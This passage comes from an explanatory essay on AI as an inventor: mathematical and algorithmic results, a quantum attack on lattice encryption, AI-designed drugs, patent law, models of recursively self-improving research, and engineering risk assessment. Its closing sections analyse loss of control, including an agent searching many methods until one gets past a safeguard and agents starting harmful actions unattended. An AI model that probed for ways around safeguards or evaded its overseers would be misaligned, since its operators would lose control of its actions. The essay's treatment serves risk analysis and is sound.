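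The Navier–Stokes result is a discovery rather than a technology. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, and according to Quanta Magazine the result has no immediate practical consequences. The proof contains a new method, but only for constructing an imaginary flow. A new algorithm is closer to what people usually mean by an invention, because a computer can run it.

### Faster algorithms

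In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of further mathematical results from an internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. For these results, people did not need to move agents around or pass ideas between them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

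One result was a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers. In 2021, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had published a method that takes about *n* log *n* steps for numbers with *n* digits, and most experts believed that no method could do better. OpenAI's model found a method that reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to very slightly less than 1. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) explains that the new algorithm builds directly on the 2021 method, but he still considers it an enormous advance because earlier record-breaking improvements had been far smaller.

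The multiplication result is better evidence of invention than the Navier–Stokes proof in one respect. In that proof, the agents completed a strategy that two people had already taken most of the way. Harvey and van der Hoeven had laid the foundation for faster multiplication, but nobody had a plan for going further because hardly anyone thought it was possible. Harvey spent two weeks studying the paper with help from Anthropic's Claude and understood only a small part of it.

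The other famous algorithm that OpenAI's models improved on computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Phones, MRI scanners and audio software all use the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965. It takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In October OpenAI's model found a slightly faster method, and in November it proved how far such improvements can go:

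*fewest operations ≈ N × √(log N)*

Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that each operation counted by this formula takes two numbers the computer already has, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. With a million samples, the FFT takes roughly 20 operations per sample and the new method, at best, roughly 4.5, which would make it four or five times as fast. In practice it would probably be slower than the FFT, because the formula leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which is most of the running time of real programs, and the constants may be huge.

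The proof is easier to trust than to use. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the Lean version on a personal computer in about four hours and found no gaps. When Ikesan changed the power of the logarithm in the theorem from one half to one third, the checker correctly rejected the altered version.

In November, OpenAI's model also settled how much further anyone could improve on Strassen and AlphaEvolve. Doubling the width of a matrix multiplies the work by 8 with the method that students learn, and by 7 with Strassen's. The model proved that the lowest possible figure for very large matrices is about 4.76, or 2 to the power 9/4. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this disproves a long-standing conjecture that the figure would be close to 4.

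AI reportedly generated the main ideas for the first algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in time proportional to the size of the network without relying on random choices. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network, such as the shortest set of cables that joins a thousand villages. Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, present the algorithm in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They write that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, adds that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, once spent about two years on the same problem.

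Moshkovitz has since studied another of OpenAI's proofs, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture holds that even when 99 percent of the equations in a system can be satisfied at once, satisfying just 1 percent of them is, in general, extremely hard for a computer. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to prove it got stuck because of the limits of two known codes (ways of representing information with redundancy). OpenAI's model devised a new code that avoids those limits. Moshkovitz and her colleagues, including the man who proposed the conjecture, took several weeks to understand the proof. This is invention in a strong sense, since the model had to build a new tool to solve the problem.

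None of these algorithms has much practical use yet. The previous best method for spanning trees was already so close to the ideal that users wouldn't notice the improvement. AlphaEvolve's modest scheduling rule has probably saved more computer time than all of these algorithms combined.

### An attack on encryption

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography could matter more in practice. Large quantum computers would break much of today's encryption, so governments and companies are switching to methods based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking this encryption requires solving a very hard problem about the grid, such as finding the point nearest to a given position. The American standards ML-KEM, which creates encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which creates digital signatures, use grids with extra structure to keep the keys short.

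In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the algorithm. The number of steps it takes grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* measures the size of the structure. Leaving out constants, that is 1,024¹⁰ steps for *n* = 1,024, a number with 31 digits. For a method that takes 2 to the power *n* steps, the number would have 309 digits.

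That doesn't make the standards unsafe today. The number of steps also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of structured blocks it contains. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a post by Aaronson, who says the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce this growth. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that even future quantum computers would need extraordinary resources to carry out the attack. Anthropic says the result has nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in both standards.

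| Result | Who posed the problem | Who found the method | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center scheduling (announced 2025) | Google's engineers | AlphaEvolve, guided by their evaluator | A simulator, then use in the data centers |
| Navier–Stokes | Clay Mathematics Institute, from an older question | OpenAI's agents, using a strategy from two mathematicians | Lean |
| Fourier transform | Mathematicians, after 1965 | OpenAI's internal model | Lean, then a blogger who rebuilt the check |
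| Minimum spanning tree | Computer scientists, decades ago | 6.2 Astra | The paper's three human authors |
| Lattice attack | Cryptographers testing their own systems | Anthropic's unreleased Claude models | Lean, with a review by outside cryptographers |

The AI's share of the work is largest in the third column. Computers also now do much of the checking that referees used to do. But people or institutions posed every problem in the table.

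### Drugs and other physical inventions

A commenter on Aaronson's post about spanning trees asked whether a long-lasting phone battery would be next. The question is fair, because batteries and drugs have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs.

One of the most advanced drugs that AI helped to design is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Researchers at the drug company Insilico Medicine chose the disease. One of their AI systems searched biological data and suggested blocking a protein called TNIK, and another designed molecules to block it. Chemists made the molecules, tested them and picked the best.

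*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of the drug with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after a deep breath than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. This is encouraging, since the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse. But the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17, the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhea. The trial mainly tested safety, and only a larger and longer one could show whether the drug slows the disease.

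The time needed for testing limits how much AI can speed up physical invention. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the protein to a molecule ready for formal safety studies. Tests in people began in 2021, and the results of this trial came out in 2025. If AI cut those 18 months to nothing, a project that then needed ten years of trials would finish only 13 percent sooner. AI could save more by proposing drugs that fail less often, because most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. But it will also take years of trials to find out whether AI's drugs do fail less often.

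Manufacturing also causes delays. A company can copy a new scheduling rule to every data center in an afternoon, but it may have to build a factory to make a new battery. The two kinds of invention also depend on each other. The algorithm for the lattice attack exists, for example, but nobody has built a quantum computer that could run it against real encryption.

### Patents and the DABUS cases

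Patent offices have had to decide whether a machine can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor and said that no person had come up with either design.

Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system as the inventor, and lost in both the United States and Britain. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that American patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", meaning a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court also ruled that an inventor must be a person, and that owning the AI system did not entitle Thaler to the patents.

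These rulings are weak evidence about what AI can do, because the courts interpreted the wording of patent laws and didn't test whether DABUS had produced the designs without help.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more flexible on the same facts. In 2024 it allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor in his patent application and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

The US Patent Office has gone further in treating AI as a tool. Its February 2024 guidance required a person who used AI to make a significant contribution to the invention, a test courts had developed to decide which people counted as co-inventors. In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance and compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and software. The office now asks only whether a person conceived the invention, which under American case law means forming "a definite and permanent idea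 of the complete and operative invention".

This standard works well when a chemist uses AI to test her own idea, but badly when the AI supplies the complete idea. Unlike a microscope, the AI can then produce a finished design. If no person conceived the invention, nobody can patent it, so a company has a strong reason to play down what its AI did. Khanna, Putterman and Song could credit AI with their main ideas without risking a patent, because American law doesn't allow patents on abstract mathematics. A drug company that gave AI the same credit for a new molecule might lose its patent.

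Mathematicians may end up with the opposite convention. Harvey doubts that human authorship of mathematical research papers can be taken seriously for much longer, and compares the problem to undergraduates handing in assignments that AI could have written. He may be too pessimistic about people who explain and simplify results, as in the spanning tree paper. But he is right that a human name on a paper no longer shows that a human found the proof.

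### Which grade AI has reached

AI has clearly reached grade 2 in mathematics and in the design of algorithms, including attacks on encryption. It finds new methods for problems that people posed, across many branches of these subjects. Eurisko reached the same grade in the 1980s, but Lenat had to add concepts by hand and sort through its ideas every morning. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt.

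The evidence for drugs is weaker. Designing a molecule to block a known protein is close to grade 1, because chemists have laid out what such a molecule must do. Suggesting TNIK as the protein to block is closer to grade 2, but people chose from the suggestions, made the drug and tested it. A successful large trial would show that the drug works, but it would not change how much of the work people did.

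Grade 3 requires a system to pose the problem as well. The closest case so far comes from the matrix multiplication paper. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that on the way to its main result, the model proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed number of steps per item. Researchers had been trying to prove such a result since the 1970s. Nobody had asked the model for this proof, and OpenAI's staff didn't notice it until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

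The model needed this result to answer the question it had been given, so it set itself an intermediate problem, as the invoice agent did when it looked for a missing address. The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes must have set each other a great many such problems in their 2.7 million messages. The model did not report what it had found, and may not have recognized it. A grade 3 inventor would go on to say that the list problem was worth solving for its own sake, or would ask a question no mathematician had thought of.

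## Does invention by AI speed up further invention?

AlphaEvolve improved a tool for making AI when it sped up the software that Google uses to train its models. This kind of feedback is much older than AI, because inventors have always used earlier inventions. It could become far stronger if AI also replaces the inventors.

### Methods of inventing

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders fertilized each corn plant with its own pollen for several generations, which produced uniform but weak lines, then crossed those lines to get vigorous offspring. No single hybrid suited every climate, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. Griliches used this to help explain why farmers in Alabama took up hybrids about a decade later than farmers in Iowa.

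In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argue that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may be a much more general method of inventing. They compare it to the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles but mattered more in microscopes and telescopes because these opened up new sciences. Their counts of papers and patents show that research on learning systems grew quickly after 2009, much of it outside computer science. This is good evidence that scientists were adopting the method, but it doesn't show that they made discoveries faster.

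With AI that can do research, an idea that halves the computing power needed to run a model lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. No earlier method of inventing increased the number of inventors in this way. A better microscope, for example, helps a biologist but doesn't create more biologists. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind's strategy chief compared self-improving AI to steam engines, which were used to build the next steam engines. The comparison holds for building the engines, but people designed each one, and a more efficient engine did not add engineers.

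### When does growth explode?

Economists have a standard formula for the pace of invention, which Charles Jones set out in 1995:

*new ideas per year = c × S^λ × A^φ*

S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas people already have, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they find only 1.68 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how earlier ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, zero if they make no difference, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because the easy ones have already been found.

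Nobody knows λ for AI research. Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each AI company's research makes its computing power about four times as effective every year. Ball then considers how much automated researchers might add to this yearly gain. If ten times as many researchers made the gain ten times as large, λ would be 1. If the gain only doubled, λ would be 0.30, and if it rose by a fifth, λ would be 0.08. Ball thinks a tenfold increase in the gain is unlikely, because human researchers may already have found most of the practical improvements.

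Suppose AI takes over research completely, so that S grows in proportion to A. The number of new ideas per year is then proportional to A^(λ+φ). If λ+φ is exactly 1, the stock of ideas grows by the same percentage every year. If it is less than 1, the percentage falls over time. If it is more than 1, the percentage keeps rising, and growth becomes explosive.

A small change in φ can therefore make an enormous difference. Take λ = 0.75, and set the constant and the starting stock of ideas to 1. With φ = 0.5, the sum is 1.25, and the stock at time *t* is

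*A = (1 − t/4)^−4*

With φ = 0, the sum is 0.75, and the stock is

*A = (1 + t/4)^4*

The table compares these two cases with what would happen if a fixed number of people did the research.

| Time | φ = 0.5, people only | φ = 0.5, AI researchers | φ = 0, people only | φ = 0, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 256 | 4 | 9.4 |
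| 4 | 9 | Infinite | 5 | 16 |

The infinite value at time 4 is not a forecast, because something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would slow the process down long before then. The units of time are arbitrary, so 4 doesn't mean four years. The two AI columns differ by less than a third at time 1, so it would be hard to tell from early observations which path the world was on.

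I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each machine designing a better one. When φ = 0, this continues forever, but the percentage improvement shrinks over time. Good's premises can therefore all be true without an explosion, unless λ + φ is greater than 1.

### Are ideas becoming harder to find?

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured research productivity, meaning the percentage growth that a given number of researchers achieves. This productivity has halved about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole. It has also fallen in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

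Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. In the table's first AI case, each doubling of the stock of ideas lets the same researchers find 41 percent more ideas per year. Since their output grows less than the stock does, the percentage growth they produce falls, just as Bloom and colleagues found. Growth still explodes because the number of AI researchers also doubles. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much harder ideas are to find each time the stock doubles, and whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

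By this standard, the two findings imply opposite outcomes. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year, but chips improved by about 35 percent a year, so ideas became only slightly harder to find with each improvement. If λ is 1, this implies a φ of about 0.8. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while technology improved by less than 2 percent, which implies a φ of about −2.1. If AI replaced all researchers and the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to the technology they worked on, λ + φ would be about 1.8 for chips, so progress would explode, and about −1.1 for the economy, where progress would keep slowing.

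AI research may be more like chips, because it has also improved very quickly. Its φ is difficult to measure, however, because companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time, and it isn't obvious which of them caused the improvement. Fast improvement in AI also wouldn't necessarily spread to the rest of the economy, where ideas seem to be much harder to find.

### Bottlenecks

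The explosive case assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, that part limits the whole, as Gwern Branwen argued about human supervisors. Suppose AI speeds up 80 percent of the work tenfold and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6*

Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, the overall speed-up could not exceed 5, because the remaining 20 percent would take as long as before. In the growth model, this puts a ceiling on S. With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, if research effort rose fivefold at the start, the stock of ideas at time 4 would be 59, compared with 9 for people alone. Growth would be much faster but not explosive.

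The ceiling on the speedup is tenfold if AI does 90 percent of the work and a hundredfold if it does 99 percent, so the last few tasks matter more than all the others. In AI research, one of these tasks may be deciding what to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026 but still lagged far behind people in the judgment needed to choose goals. Ball makes a similar point about generating interesting hypotheses, though he asks whether models need to have great ideas if one brilliant person can use a large number of models to test their own ideas.

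The amount of code people write is one test of how strict such a bottleneck is. According to Anthropic, each of its engineers was adding about eight times as much code as before, though the company says this overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose researchers originally spent half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needed fixed amounts of both. Instant coding would then let them finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, either a lot of the code was useless or extra code can replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

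In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa worked out what an eightfold increase implies if the code is worth writing. The answer depends on how easily extra code can replace other work, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. His model gives these results when researchers divide their time as productively as possible:

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Increase in total research output |
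|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding extremely fast for researchers to produce so much code while now spending 83 percent of their time on other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code, because researchers spend most of their time coding.

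An almost threefold increase is probably too high, given Anthropic's caution about the figure. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The model also leaves out the computing power researchers need to run their experiments. A team that designs three times as many experiments cannot run them all unless it gets more chips or uses less computing power for each one.

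### What the AI companies report

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its agents do, reporting in September 2026 that its research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this counts the hours agents run, not their discoveries. An agent that repeats a failed approach all night adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

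OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) comes closer to measuring useful work. It estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results vary greatly between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

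The share of time saved is smaller than these success rates, because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task if the agent fails. The average time then falls from 3 hours to 2.75 at a 25 percent success rate, 2.1 at 46 percent and 1.1 at 79 percent. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers may avoid tasks that agents are bad at, which would make agents look better than they are, or give them harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

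In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses the same report to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that if the trend in METR's time horizons continued to hold, leading models should complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours 80 percent of the time. From the companies' internal data, he estimates that agents reach that reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimate from METR's trend is 133 times the one for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google.

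The gap is probably real, because METR's tasks have clear answers and everyday research often doesn't. But it may be smaller than Naam calculates, because researchers may hand over some tasks that are impossible for anyone. Naam discusses this objection. Such tasks would lower the success rate however good the agents were. An agent that fails one short task in five can still save time if its mistakes are obvious, though much less if a person has to repeat the work to find them.

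Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

One would expect this if the remaining human work were a bottleneck. But six weeks later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not go as far as claiming that the process ran without people.

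The two statements could both be true. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, and AI could have helped it finish and release them sooner without making the underlying technology improve faster. AI's effect could also have changed after the October report. Until Google publishes figures that support the later remark, the report deserves more weight because it set out a formal assessment. The remark came in an interview with an executive whose company is spending up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026 and has to persuade investors that the spending will pay off.

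### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

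The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measurement uses an index of scores from many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

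Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that Anthropic made one sudden jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. That conclusion is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

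METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If so, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions, so there is good reason to take them seriously. But nobody else can check how METR reached them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

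If AI made researchers twice as productive and then stopped getting better at research, progress would be faster for a while, but ideas would keep getting harder to find and there would be no explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, meaning that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason for concern, but not finding a bottleneck in eleven weeks is weaker evidence than seeing the pace rise several times in a row.

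A new training method can also speed up progress once without starting a feedback loop. In an April 2026 analysis, the research institute Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures of AI capability. It linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed the method used to train these models, and its benefits could run out.

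### Scientists outside the AI companies

AI could also speed up research in other sciences, but saved time doesn't translate directly into discoveries. If AI saved a scientist seven hours of a 45-hour week, she could do the same work in 38 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast.

The gain could be smaller still if AI saved time only at the early stages of research, because later stages, such as testing and checking, would then become the bottleneck. If AI helps a chemist think of twenty new electrolytes in a morning but her laboratory can test only two a week, most of them will join a backlog.

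A growing backlog still has some value, because the chemist can choose the two most promising candidates from a longer list. AI might speed up discovery considerably if it is good at predicting which candidates will work.

Asking scientists how much time AI saves them is a weak way to measure its effect, because people are bad at estimating this. When METR surveyed AI use in 2026, it warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR also found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the risks of automated research, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

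### What measurements would settle the question?

Leaders of several AI companies acknowledged in a joint statement, reproduced in Clark's newsletter, that it is hard to predict exactly how much automating AI research will accelerate progress. Anthropic's policy defines a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarizes it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly have caused the increase. Anthropic said in November that it might cross this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

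The threshold can show that AI has sped up research, but not that the process is compounding. To test for compounding, a company would have to measure whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls as the technology improves. Each doubling of the stock of ideas raises that rate by 19 percent in the table's explosive case and lowers it by 16 percent in the other case. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is much too wide a range for researchers to detect such a difference from a single doubling, so they would need to follow several.

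They would also need a better measure of progress than benchmark scores. One possibility is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, since better ideas reduce that amount and more chips do not. If a company recorded this measure every few months, along with how many researchers it had, how much work its agents did and how much computing power it used for experiments, economists could begin to estimate λ and φ separately.

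Experiments could show more directly what AI contributes, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR used to compare how long software developers took on tasks with and without AI. In February 2026, it reported that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained probably benefited least from it, so the results underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time reliably when a developer ran several agents at once.

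A company could avoid the first problem by giving every team AI but varying the model. It could randomly assign its newest model to half of its research teams and last year's model to the others, then compare how much each group improved the next model with the same computing power. This would be the most direct test of whether better AI speeds up the development of better AI, but it would slow the company's progress somewhat, which may be why no company has reported doing it.

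Other data could help locate the bottlenecks. In *Import AI 448*, Clark describes 14 measures of automated AI research, proposed in a paper by researchers at the University of Oxford and GovAI, an AI governance research group. They include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. If the share of time spent checking AI's work kept growing while progress stayed steady, checking would probably be the bottleneck. The case for an explosion would be much stronger if people were doing less and less of every task and progress kept accelerating.

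Even clear answers about AI research would not settle what happens in chemistry or medicine. In those fields, it would be useful to measure how long it takes to get from a hypothesis to a confirmed result, and what share of AI's proposals survive testing. A laboratory could start recording both now. It could also test a random sample of the hypotheses left in its backlog to find out whether AI had picked the right ones to try first.

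## How the three properties change the analysis of risk

Faster progress in AI is more worrying because engineers cannot assess an AI system the way they assess a reactor or a power station. Their usual method assumes that a machine causes harm only when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake or misuses it. Initiation, choice and invention each weaken a different part of that method. However, a system with these properties can also prevent some accidents that a simpler machine would cause.

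### How engineers analyze the risk of a tool

The biggest influence on the method was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large study to break a catastrophic accident into smaller events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities.

Engineers list the ways a machine could do harm, estimate how often each part fails, add barriers, and restrict who may use the machine. They draw two kinds of diagram to help with the estimates. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what follows depending on whether each safeguard works.

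Suppose a power line overloads ten times a year. A relay, which is an automatic switch, should disconnect the line before it overheats, and a second relay backs up the first. If each relay fails once in a thousand overloads, then

*accidents per year = 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000*

The line will have one accident every 100,000 years only if the relays fail independently. If one technician sets both, and a wrong setting disables the pair once in 10,000 overloads, the line will have an accident about every 1,000 years. Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure.

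Ordinary software made it hard to assess risk from measured failure rates long before AI did. A relay's maker can measure how often it fails because relays wear out, whereas a software bug is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the program receives an input that triggers it. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), software engineers therefore follow stricter development procedures for more dangerous uses instead of relying on measured failure rates.

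### The current classification of AI risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers people who use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable performance and loss of control. Systemic risks, such as job losses and growing reliance on AI for decisions, come from widespread use and can arise even if every system works properly.

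The engineers' method already allows for misuse and breakdowns, so fraud and unreliable performance fit it fairly well. Loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction, fits it badly, because a system that evaded its overseers to finish a task could be performing that task extremely well.

The report gives three conditions for loss of control. A system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and its surroundings must give it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on what the system can reach, what it has permission to do and how critical the surrounding infrastructure is (the report's examples include an energy grid).

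The report also found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025. METR's later time horizon measurements and the security incidents of 2026 make that finding less certain. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) concludes that safety tests, incident records and expert assessments all indicate rising pressure from the risks of advanced AI. The incident records are probably the weakest evidence of the three, because incidents would increase with the number of users even if AI were no more dangerous.

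### Which assumption each property weakens

The ability to initiate action adds a risk of accidents that happen without any part failing or any user triggering them. For example, an always-on agent might start a harmful action when its timer goes off at three in the morning and the control room is empty. Passwords and licenses don't prevent such accidents, because they only control who may use the machine.

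Initiation also makes it harder to estimate how often accidents could happen. A crane can drop its load only while someone is using it to lift something, so engineers can estimate the frequency of accidents from its hours of use. An agent decides how many actions to take, so its hours of use are a less reliable guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people have less opportunity to intervene before an agent's failure causes harm.

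A machine that can choose between methods can look for one that gets past a safeguard. When engineers multiply the failure rates of two relays to estimate how often both will fail, they assume the machine isn't doing this. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 out of every 100 methods of exceeding a limit. If a machine only ever uses one method, the safeguard will either always stop it or never stop it. An agent that tries 100 unrelated methods has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance would be lower if the methods resembled each other and higher if the agent learned from its failures.

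Security engineers have always had this problem, since burglars respond to locks. But Jackson and colleagues note that the standard cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. Unlike a burglar, an agent also has legitimate work that requires access, so its owner can't simply lock it out.

A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on others, could represent a barrier that is more likely to fail against a more capable agent. However, experts find it hard to estimate these probabilities well.

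Because AI can invent, a list of its hazards may be incomplete. A fault tree begins with an accident that somebody has thought of, but AI can produce routes to failure that nobody has included in the tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares the assessor's task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. If the list is incomplete, the sum of the listed risks is only a minimum estimate of the total risk.

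Inventions can also outlast the system that made them. If Anthropic switched off the model that found the attack on lattice encryption, other people could still use the published algorithm.

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to search for hazards more systematically. Assessors would go through what a system can do, what it knows, what it can reach and which parts of society it could affect, then look for dangerous combinations, rather than start from well-known disasters. They would estimate each risk only roughly, for example to the nearest factor of ten, and leave a margin for risks they had missed. Rough estimates are better than falsely precise ones, but nobody can prove that the search is complete or know how large the margin should be. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has not agreed on a best method.

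### One power grid under two kinds of control

A power grid shows how these differences could arise. Suppose a city needs 500 megawatts. A distant dam sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a local gas plant charges $80. The line from the dam can carry 400 megawatts before its cables overheat.

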